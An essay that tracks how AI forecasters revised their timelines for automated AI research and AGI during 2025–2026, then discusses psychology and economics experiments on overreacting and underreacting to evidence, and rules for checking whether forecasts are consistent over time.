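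A reader asked whether this put too much weight on one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. The objection is fair about GPT-5, but Greenblatt also relied on months of results from other models. His estimate of 170 days per doubling was weaker. Doubling had taken about 135 days so far that year, but he suspected that OpenAI's o3 model had caused a one-time jump and that the old rate would resume, which was a reasonable reading of a few months of data. Later results favoured a lasting change in the rate, and he now puts the doubling time for 2025 at about three and a half months.

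The same evidence can reasonably move people in opposite directions. In an online discussion of the change from seven-month to four-month doubling, one forecaster suggested that people who had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 should lower their estimate a bit, those at 20–25% should keep theirs, and those at 10% or less should probably raise theirs. This makes sense if fast but steady progress is most likely when AGI is moderately near, because such progress is then evidence against both an arrival within two years and a wait of many decades.

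### The turn in early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and programmers found that they could leave it to do substantial projects alone. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he felt that a powerful "alien tool" had arrived. Wiblin could find no new idea behind the change. Sceptics had said that AI lacked several abilities, such as learning continually from experience, and it still seemed to lack them. As far as he could tell, developers had used more data, computing power and reinforcement learning until agents made few enough mistakes at each step to finish long tasks. By the definition used here, this was a surprising result from a known method, and it moved forecasts more than many new methods have.

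In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% back up to about 26%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. This was almost exactly his original estimate, even though more than a year had passed. He gave a slightly easier milestone a 30% chance. He wrote that one model beating his expectations would not have meant much, because some variation is normal, but Opus 4.6 beat them again a few months later.

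He had also run agents on very large software projects and found that they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until it passes, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Most AI research is harder to check, and he thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its coding.

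The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts at about the same time. Its milestone for automated coding is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave these reasons:

- METR had improved its set of tasks, and the new version showed a faster trend.
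- Newly tested models, including Opus 4.6, had kept to that trend.
- They had been assuming that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and changed this to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need an 80% success rate on tasks of about three years before it could automate coding. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year.

The last reason is a judgement about how hard the goal is. A threefold cut saves about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months, so it could explain a good part of Kokotajlo's move. The rest was mostly catching up with a trend already under way. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the existing trend line at a 50% success rate, and about on it at 80%.

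| Forecaster and milestone | Early 2025 | Later in 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2028 | End of 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Kokotajlo: median for automated coding | | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland: median for automated coding | | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt: chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | 26% |

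The project also compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, that progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a reason not to revise expectations with each new result. She gave a 60% chance that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be between 15 and 40 hours, with a median of 24. She then decided in Planned Obsolescence that this was much too conservative. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her original median looks good.

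### The Mythos jump

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Claude models had improved steadily for two years, and Mythos then brought about six months of progress at that rate in three months.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an alarmed reading of the jump, converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, it estimated a horizon of 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. METR's existing tasks were too short to check this estimate. In November, METR found a horizon less than a third as long for the best public models, which came out later.

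Wiblin's less dramatic explanation was that Mythos was a much bigger model, and bigger models usually perform better. If the rumours are right, it had perhaps five times as many adjustable connections as its predecessor. Anthropic may have built a model of that size earlier than the trend implied. The next version came two months later and seemed to improve at the old rate, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos heavily in their research. That pattern would make Mythos a jump in capability rather than the start of faster progress. Wiblin expected similar jumps every year or two, whenever a developer could afford a new largest model. He stressed that he had only two data points and said a renewed speed-up in Anthropic's next release would be a big deal.

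By November the level-jump reading looked weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The results from Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that pattern, but outsiders did not have them in July, so Wiblin's explanation was reasonable at the time.

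### Wiblin's ledger

Wiblin's review of the first half of 2026 is useful because he sorted the evidence by whether it had surprised him.

| Evidence | Effect on Wiblin's timeline |
|---|---|
| Very useful agents, about a year earlier than he might have guessed | Shorter |
| AI companies' revenue, which grew faster than almost anyone had expected | Shorter |
| Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research | Shorter |
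| The Mythos jump, about three months ahead of schedule | Shorter |
| Long reasoning, which cost less than he had thought | Shorter |
| An original mathematical result from an OpenAI model | Unclear |
| Time horizons doubling every four months | None |
| Poor results on messy real-world tasks, such as running a café | Longer |

The time-horizon trend, the best-known evidence in the table, didn't change his forecast because he had expected it to continue. He did update on reasoning costs, which he had been wrong about. In January he had suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models compute for longer on each question, which would eventually make AI more expensive than people. Redwood Research then found that, on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful AI attempt had stayed at about 3% of the cost of a human. Models were reasoning for longer mainly because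 people were giving them bigger tasks.

All this shortened his timeline by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he thought it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. The five surprises all pointed in the same direction, but they justify a smaller shift than five independent ones would because the first three are closely related. Agents that write good software are likely to bring in revenue and speed up Anthropic's research, so most of the information in those three came from the agents themselves.

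### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest revisions of the year followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Without payment from Anthropic, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of that period came after reasoning models appeared, so the baseline was already fast. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR estimated a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other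 causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's later tests of public models found weaker judgement, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

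METR was confident, however, that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such risks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

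### November's revisions

METR's findings led Lifland and colleagues to publish a new forecast within a week. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the team's shortest timeline, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, everyone on the team expected it in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

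They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI and tried several ways of extending it, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use Anthropic's own data, including employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. An unusual year at the company would affect all of those methods. The February date also depends on the most extreme assumptions in the model, since fewer than 4% of the simulated futures had shown such a large speed-up, even on Kokotajlo's settings. The team tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they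 were open about publishing in a hurry. Large revisions made sense for people who had considered the result so unlikely, but that doesn't show how reliable the new dates are.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also considered the findings very important. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

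Mowshowitz barely changed his forecast, and thought that anyone who needed to make a major revision must have made a mistake earlier. That is too strong as a general rule, because careful forecasters should expect an occasional big surprise. But he had a point in this case, because Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up when it released Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. People who trusted the company's account of itself could have revised their forecasts part of the way then, while METR's assessment gave everyone else new evidence because it was independent.

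### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, just after Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project shortened their timelines. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047, close to the median expert's 2050.

The panel's forecasts had also risen, though by much less. In mid-2025 and again later, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

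Their short-term forecasts help explain the late dates. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is almost exactly what doubling every seven months, the pace before reasoning models, would give. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. The typical expert therefore forecast a return to the older pace after about 18 months of faster growth. METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

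The experts expected even slower progress on the next question, predicting an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would reach that level in autumn 2027. The superforecasters predicted 2028. These answers suggest that many panellists had not fully accounted for the measured trend. But someone who thinks software tests reveal little about most jobs could correct all these forecasts and still expect AGI around 2050.

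### Definitions and beliefs

Much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters comes from using different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple a median timeline of only a few years. Her definition of fully automated AI research allowed progress to slow by up to 25% if the leading company fired its technical staff, while Greenblatt's allows only about 5%.

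Cotra and Greenblatt have also forecast some nearly identical milestones. One is "parity" in AI research, when a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. In the spring of 2026, Cotra's median for this was early 2030 and Greenblatt's was early 2031. For parity across the whole industrial base behind AI, including mines, factories and chip-making, their dates were mid-2032 and late 2034, though Greenblatt's version also covers winning wars. Going from the first milestone to the second added about two and a half years to Cotra's date and nearly four to Greenblatt's, while their dates for the first were only a year apart.

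The gap between a forecaster's medians for two milestones can differ from the time they expect between those milestones. Greenblatt's median for AI that outdoes top experts at everything was about three and a half years after his median for research parity. But if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects the rest to take only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and together those chances push the later median further out.

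Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about whether they assumed this, so a little of the change since the spring may come from leaving out regulation and voluntary pauses. The panel's question had no such condition, but it required a commercially available system at a limited cost. It also asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the first such system.

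These differences might explain a few years of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project, but not twenty. The panel's AGI only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, while the project's nearest equivalent has to outdo top experts at virtually all mental tasks, so on ability alone the project's milestone should arrive later. Yet in spring 2026 Kokotajlo's median for it was mid-2029, and in November the team gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the easier milestone by 2039, so most of the gap is a real disagreement about how soon AI will have these abilities.

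## Why do people overreact to some breakthroughs and underreact to others?

The panel and the AI Futures Project saw much the same evidence and changed their forecasts by very different amounts, but nobody knows the correct forecast. Psychologists and economists avoid this problem by running experiments with urns, cards and invented companies, where the correct answer follows from the rules. People overreact in some of these experiments and underreact in others, in a fairly predictable pattern.

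### Has the urn changed?

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, asked people to judge whether a source of evidence had changed. A computer drew balls one at a time from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue urn. After each ball, subjects gave the probability that the switch had happened.

The correct answer depends on the colours drawn, the chance of a switch before each draw, and how strongly each ball's colour indicates which urn it came from. With 60/40 urns, the red urn is 60% red and the blue urn is 60% blue, so a blue ball is 1.5 times as likely to be drawn from the blue urn as from the red one. With 90/10 urns, it is nine times as likely.

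Suppose the first three balls are all blue. The switch may have come before the first, second or third ball, or not at all. The table gives the chance that each of these happens and all three balls are blue. For example, the top left figure is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.43%.

| What happened | 60/40 urns, 2% chance of switching | 90/10 urns, 10% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.43% | 7.29% |
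| Switch before the second ball | 0.28% | 0.73% |
| Switch before the third ball | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| No switch | 6.02% | 0.07% |
| Correct probability of a switch | 13% | 99% |

The bottom row is the sum of the first three rows divided by the sum of all four. A subject who sees the same three balls should be fairly sure in one setting that nothing has changed, and almost certain in the other that something has.

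People's answers differ too little between such settings. They respond mainly to the balls and too little to the process that produces them, which Massey and Wu call "system neglect". As a result, people tend to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and to underreact when signals are clear and change is common. This prediction is relative, so a cautious person might underreact everywhere, but should do so most when signals are clear and change is common.

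Massey and Wu first tested 40 people at the University of Chicago, who each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. The screen always showed both numbers, and accurate answers earned more money. The subjects underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. With the clearest balls and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by only 12. With the noisiest balls and the rarest switches, it should have raised the estimate by 6 points but raised it by only 2. A red ball, a sign that nothing has changed, should have lowered the typical estimate by about 3 points but had almost no effect.

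Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern, since someone who should answer 99% has almost no room to err upwards. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, using sequences whose correct final answer was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, three reds followed by three blues gives 41% with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of switching. Red, red, blue, red, blue, red looks much less like a switch, but it also gives 41% with 80/20 urns and a 15% chance of switching. The subjects still gave higher probabilities when the balls suggested a switch than when the settings did, and 29 of the 32 mostly followed the predicted pattern.

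In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. The ideal strategy is to start predicting blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable setting, students started on average when the correct probability of a switch was only 11%. In the clearest and least stable setting, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas a similar group had underreacted when stating probabilities. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a number too timidly, but can't make a small adjustment when choosing between two colours. Similarly, after an AI breakthrough, a forecaster might move a median too little while a company changes its whole strategy too soon.

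*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner and found the same pattern. (George Wu is an author of both papers.) On average, the subjects acted as if a 1% chance of switching were 3.7% and a 10% chance were 6.5%. They also acted as if the likelihood ratio of a ball were 2 instead of 1.5 for the 60/40 urns, and 3.5 instead of 9 for the 90/10 urns. Suppose someone with exactly these errors sees three blue balls. With a 1% chance of switching and the 60/40 urns, they would answer 36% when the correct answer is 7%. With a 10% chance and the 90/10 urns, they would answer 82% when the correct answer is 99%.

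Subjects who were insensitive to the chance of switching were not especially insensitive to how informative the balls were, and the two sensitivities appeared in different brain networks. So these may be separate mistakes, and a forecaster could make one without the other. The journal's reviewers warned that other mechanisms could produce the same answers, such as subjects pulling each number towards the average of those they had seen during the experiment.

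### The strength and weight of evidence

System neglect builds on a distinction the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky made in 1992 between the strength of evidence, which is how striking it is, and its weight, which is how reliable it is. Massey and Wu illustrate this with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, when you don't know which side. Four heads in five flips is striking, but the sample is small. Thirty-two heads in 60 flips looks like almost nothing, but it is slightly stronger evidence that the coin favors heads.

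The 60 flips are better evidence that the coin favours heads, although people find the five flips more convincing. Each head is 7/3 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and each tail cancels one head, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. The five flips have a difference of three, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 13, and the 60 flips have a difference of four, which gives about 30.

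A spectacular AI demonstration is like the five flips, and a long run of modest gains is like the 60 flips. Forecasters will probably give the demonstration too much credit relative to the modest gains, if those gains are independent.

### Weak signals and strong signals

Most earlier laboratory work had found that people underreact to evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) noticed in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that these experiments had rarely used weak evidence. In every study that gave people a single signal of the usual type, the signal was right at least 60% of the time.

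They propose that people usually know which way news should move them but have only a rough idea how far. Because their estimate is rough, they pull it towards the strength of typical news, which makes weak news seem stronger than it is and strong news weaker. "Strength" here means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it already includes what Griffin and Tversky called weight. In the simplest version of the model:

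perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

Someone who judged every signal correctly would have k = 1 and β = 1. A β below 1 means perceived strength rises too slowly as true strength rises.

Their first test used two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. The computer picked a deck at random and showed one card, and 500 people recruited online judged which deck it came from. Nearly all shifted their judgments in the right direction, but they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. People switched from overreacting to underreacting when 64% of the deck was of one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a follow-up with another 500 people and different starting probabilities, the switch came at 68%, a ratio of about 2.1.

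The first experiment gave k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The table applies these values to a forecaster who initially gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040.

| Likelihood ratio of the news | Correct new probability | New probability with the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| 1.2 | 23% | 24% |
| 1.8 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 43% | 39% |
| 20 | 83% | 65% |

Small overreactions to weak news can add up because AI news arrives every day. Ten independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05, should together move this forecaster from 20% to 29%. If the forecaster overreacted to each item by the typical amount, the forecast would reach 38%. If half the items pointed the other way, the errors would cancel, but the forecast would still swing more than it should.

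Results from card decks might only reflect how people handle arithmetic, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A shot late in the game is stronger evidence about the result than an early one. Fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight given by a calculator based on past games, but gave fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of the calculator's weight.

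The values of k and β from this experiment put the crossover at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The point at which people begin to underreact therefore varies, perhaps with the strength of the news they are used to. Nobody has measured it for AI forecasters, so we can't reliably use 1.8 to judge whether they overreacted.

The other two settings were markets, where mistakes cost money. Augenblick and colleagues examined bets on about 260,000 sports events and options on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2018. They compared how much prices moved with how much uncertainty those movements removed. Betting prices moved too much early in a game, when events reveal little about the result, and generally too little near the end. Option prices overreacted until about two weeks before the options expired, then underreacted. This evidence is less direct, because the correct probabilities are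 unknown and other biases can also make prices move too much.

*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) gives a reason for caution about attributing over-inference to individuals. It estimated many biases together in a laboratory experiment, and over-inference looked less common than it had seemed. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak will continue, and most biases averaged out across people. The errors in the two markets did not average out, even though markets combine many people's judgements.

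### Judging causes and forecasting outcomes

How strongly people react also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, described invented firms to 279 people. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, people gave either the probability that the firm was good or a forecast of the next month's growth.

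The two questions have the same numerical answer. If the firm has a 70% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Yet people underreacted to one and overreacted to the other.

| Question | Answers that underreacted | Answers that overreacted | Average change | Correct average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 61% | 24% | 14 points | 23 points |
| How much will it grow next month? | 40% | 54% | 33 points | 23 points |

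People took different shortcuts in the two tasks. When judging the firm, they left their starting probability unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting growth, they answered as if certain about the firm in 20% of cases, and in another 12% they repeated the growth they had just seen. These shortcuts seem to explain most of the gap.

The gap between forecasts and judgements about the firm is better established than the overreaction. When Fan and colleagues dropped answers that moved in the wrong direction or fell outside the range from 0 to 100, forecasts no longer showed overreaction on average, but the gap remained. The same was true in a version where the share price could only go up or down.

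The experiment suggests that people will react more strongly when asked for a forecast, such as "What will AI be able to do next year?", than when asked about an underlying cause, such as "Does this method work for tasks in general?" Whether the stronger reaction is an overreaction depends on how the thing being forecast behaves. Repeating the latest figure is an overreaction when figures scatter around a fixed average, as these firms' growth did. Record scores on an AI test can only rise, so a forecaster who repeats the latest record will underreact. The superforecasters' first predictions for the MATH benchmark stayed close to the score AI had just reached, which looks like this mistake.

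Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain all these patterns with one model. In their model, the strength of a signal depends on several features. People start from what experience has taught them to expect and adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to it. If they neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as Augenblick and colleagues found. Neglecting several can make them too sensitive to another, so that they overreact to both weak and strong signals.

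A forecaster who treats a very noisy AI test as reliable may overreact to both small and large gains on it. Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support their model. But applying the model to AI would require knowing which features forecasters neglect, and these experiments can't show that.

### What carries over to AI

The subjects in the urn experiments could see the switching rate and the mix of colours on screen. Nobody knows how often a new AI method changes the pace of progress, or how much more likely a given demonstration is if AGI is near. AI Impacts' count of technological jumps gives only a rough upper limit for the first number. Massey and Wu accept that people lack these numbers in most real decisions, and say more research is needed on how people estimate them.

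The numbers are unknown, which makes it harder to call a forecaster biased. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, pulling a rough estimate towards the typical value can be the best use of limited information. A forecaster who reacts similarly to weak and strong AI results has made a mistake only if there was a practical way to tell the two apart. Forecasters could have judged the strength of the evidence on cold fusion, because the missing neutrons were public knowledge, and on the MATH benchmark, because the record had just risen sharply.

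The urns also show that knowing how often change happens matters most when the evidence is weak. After three blue balls from the 60/40 urns, raising the chance of a switch from 2% to 10% raises the correct probability that a switch has occurred from 13% to 48%. With the 90/10 urns, the same change raises it only from 95% to 99%. Similarly, a forecaster needs a good estimate of how often real changes happen if an AI result could easily have occurred without one, but the estimate matters much less if the result would otherwise have been very unlikely. It therefore makes sense to work out first how strongly the result points to a real change.

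Doubt about how informative the evidence is should lower a forecast more than one might expect. Suppose a subject knows that the chance of a switch is 2% but thinks the urns are equally likely to be 60/40 or 90/10. After three blue balls, the probability of a switch would be 13% with 60/40 urns and 95% with 90/10 urns. The correct overall probability is 29%, well below the midpoint of 54%. While the red urn is in use, 90/10 urns produce very few blue balls, so three in a row make 60/40 urns four times as likely as 90/10 urns. Similarly, a series of startling AI demonstrations is partly evidence that startling demonstrations are easy to produce.

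The pattern in the experiments fits some of the earlier cases. The evidence for cold fusion was noisy, discoveries of that kind almost never happen, and many people overreacted. Language models' test scores in 2022 were clear evidence from a fast-changing field, and forecasters underreacted. But it is easy to call evidence noisy once a claim has failed. The explanation is useful for a new breakthrough only if forecasters judge how noisy the evidence is before they know the outcome.

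The assumption that people know which way to shift their expectations also fails for some AI news. For example, many people saw GPT-5 as a disappointment, although it was on trend. Augenblick and colleagues' model predicts that people who are unsure of the direction will generally underreact.

Incentives may add to these errors, but they aren't needed to explain them, since subjects erred even when they were paid to be accurate. Massey and Wu suggest that a business with a stake in the old way of doing things might be slower to notice a change, but they did not test this. Gonzalez-Fernandez found that biases based on people's preferences, like over-inference, looked less common once he accounted for other errors.

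The evidence about the effect of press coverage is better. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ran paid online experiments and found that false numbers had little or no effect on people's beliefs after a correction, while false stories continued to influence them. Newspapers usually report a breakthrough as a story, so it may still have some influence on readers' beliefs after a retraction.

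## How can one tell whether a forecaster has moved too much or too little?

The probabilities a forecaster publishes over time have to be consistent with one another, and anyone can check that before AGI arrives. Checking a forecast against a correct answer, as the experimenters did with urns, is possible only once AGI arrives or the forecast date passes.

### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

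Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. Suppose also that an important new method has a 30% chance of appearing next year if AGI will arrive by 2040, and a 10% chance if it won't. The forecaster can work out in advance how to revise the 20% estimate if the method appears and how to revise it if it doesn't.

- The chance that the method appears is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. The forecast would then rise to 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 43%.
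- The chance that it doesn't appear is 86%. The forecast would then fall to 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 16%.

The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.20, or 20%, the same as the original forecast. This would be true with any numbers, because the two terms cover every way AGI could arrive by 2040. The 0.06 is the chance that the method appears and AGI arrives by then, and the 0.14 is the chance that the method doesn't appear and AGI still arrives by then. A forecaster who expected the later forecasts to average 30% would already have reason to say 30%.

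The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, even if they had expected better models. The rule limits how often this should happen. If someone gives an event a 10% chance but sees a 60% chance of later giving it 20%, their later probability would average at least 12%, more than the current 10%, because it can't fall below zero in the other cases. So nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. These limits hold however many times the forecaster updates, because the same calculation applies if they imagine freezing the forecast at the moment it doubles.

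Carlsmith himself broke this rule, or at least came close to breaking it. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled that figure. He had also given a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, so the 5% implied that if they arrived, he expected to be about 92% sure that humanity would be fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be far more frightened than that. He blames the gap on his gut feelings, because advanced AI had seemed abstract to him until he could talk to it.

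A forecaster who misjudges how much a new model will change their estimate can lose money. Suppose a forecaster expects to put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 20% once the next big model is out, and promises to sell someone a ticket then for $30. The ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040. If the model is so impressive firsthand that the forecaster's estimate jumps to 50%, the forecaster has to sell the ticket for $30 when it now seems worth $50.

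The rule applies only to later beliefs that the forecaster trusts. People who are afraid of flying may know that they will think a crash likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to think so today. If a forecast rises further than the rule allows, the rule doesn't show whether the old figure or the new one is wrong. Carlsmith advises people to adopt whatever figure now seems right and admit the earlier mistake. Holding the new estimate down for consistency would prolong the error.

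### When the direction is predictable

A forecaster can legitimately expect to move in a particular direction, so the rule is too strong when people state it, as they sometimes do, as "you should never be able to predict which way you will change your mind". The forecaster in the first example had an 86% chance of lowering the forecast next year, but the unlikely rise of 23 points balanced the likely fall of about 4. Similarly, a person who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly more confident.

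Katja Grace suggested a case to Carlsmith in which people can expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. A boat is going down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign after the first mile telling them so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. They will probably pass the first mile without seeing a sign, which will raise their risk to 10%.

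Someone who thinks AGI is likely and its dangers are modest is in a similar position, and should expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer. But the passengers' risk rises only from 8% to 10%. If they raise their estimate to 50% when no sign appears, they have either learned something else or made a mistake earlier.

### Why a median date moves later by itself

The averaging rule holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2031, but not necessarily for a median date. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 2% chance in each of the following 25. The table shows how three summaries of this forecast change if the only news in 2027 is whether AGI has arrived.

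| | Start of 2027 | A year later, no AGI (90% chance) | AGI arrived in 2027 (10% chance) | Average of the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | 50% | 44% | 100% | 50% |
| Mean date | Start of 2037 | Early 2038 | Mid-2027 | Start of 2037 |
| Median date | End of 2031 | Mid-2034 | Mid-2027 | Late 2033 |

A year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, so the forecaster has to spread the remaining probability over later ones. In this case the median will probably move two and a half years later within a single year, although nothing surprising has happened. Even after averaging in the small chance that AGI arrives, the forecaster can expect the median to move almost two years later. The first two rows don't drift in this way. (The mean works here only because this forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive eventually.)

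A forecaster who keeps the same median for a year has therefore usually moved, because without encouraging news the date would have slipped.

### The movement test

The doubling rule catches large one-way revisions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a test for forecasters who change their minds too often or too little. It defines uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain either way. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. If the forecaster updates correctly, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

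This follows from the averaging rule. Suppose a forecaster moves from p to q. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). Since p is already known and the average value of q is p, this expression averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with the probability that two fair coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

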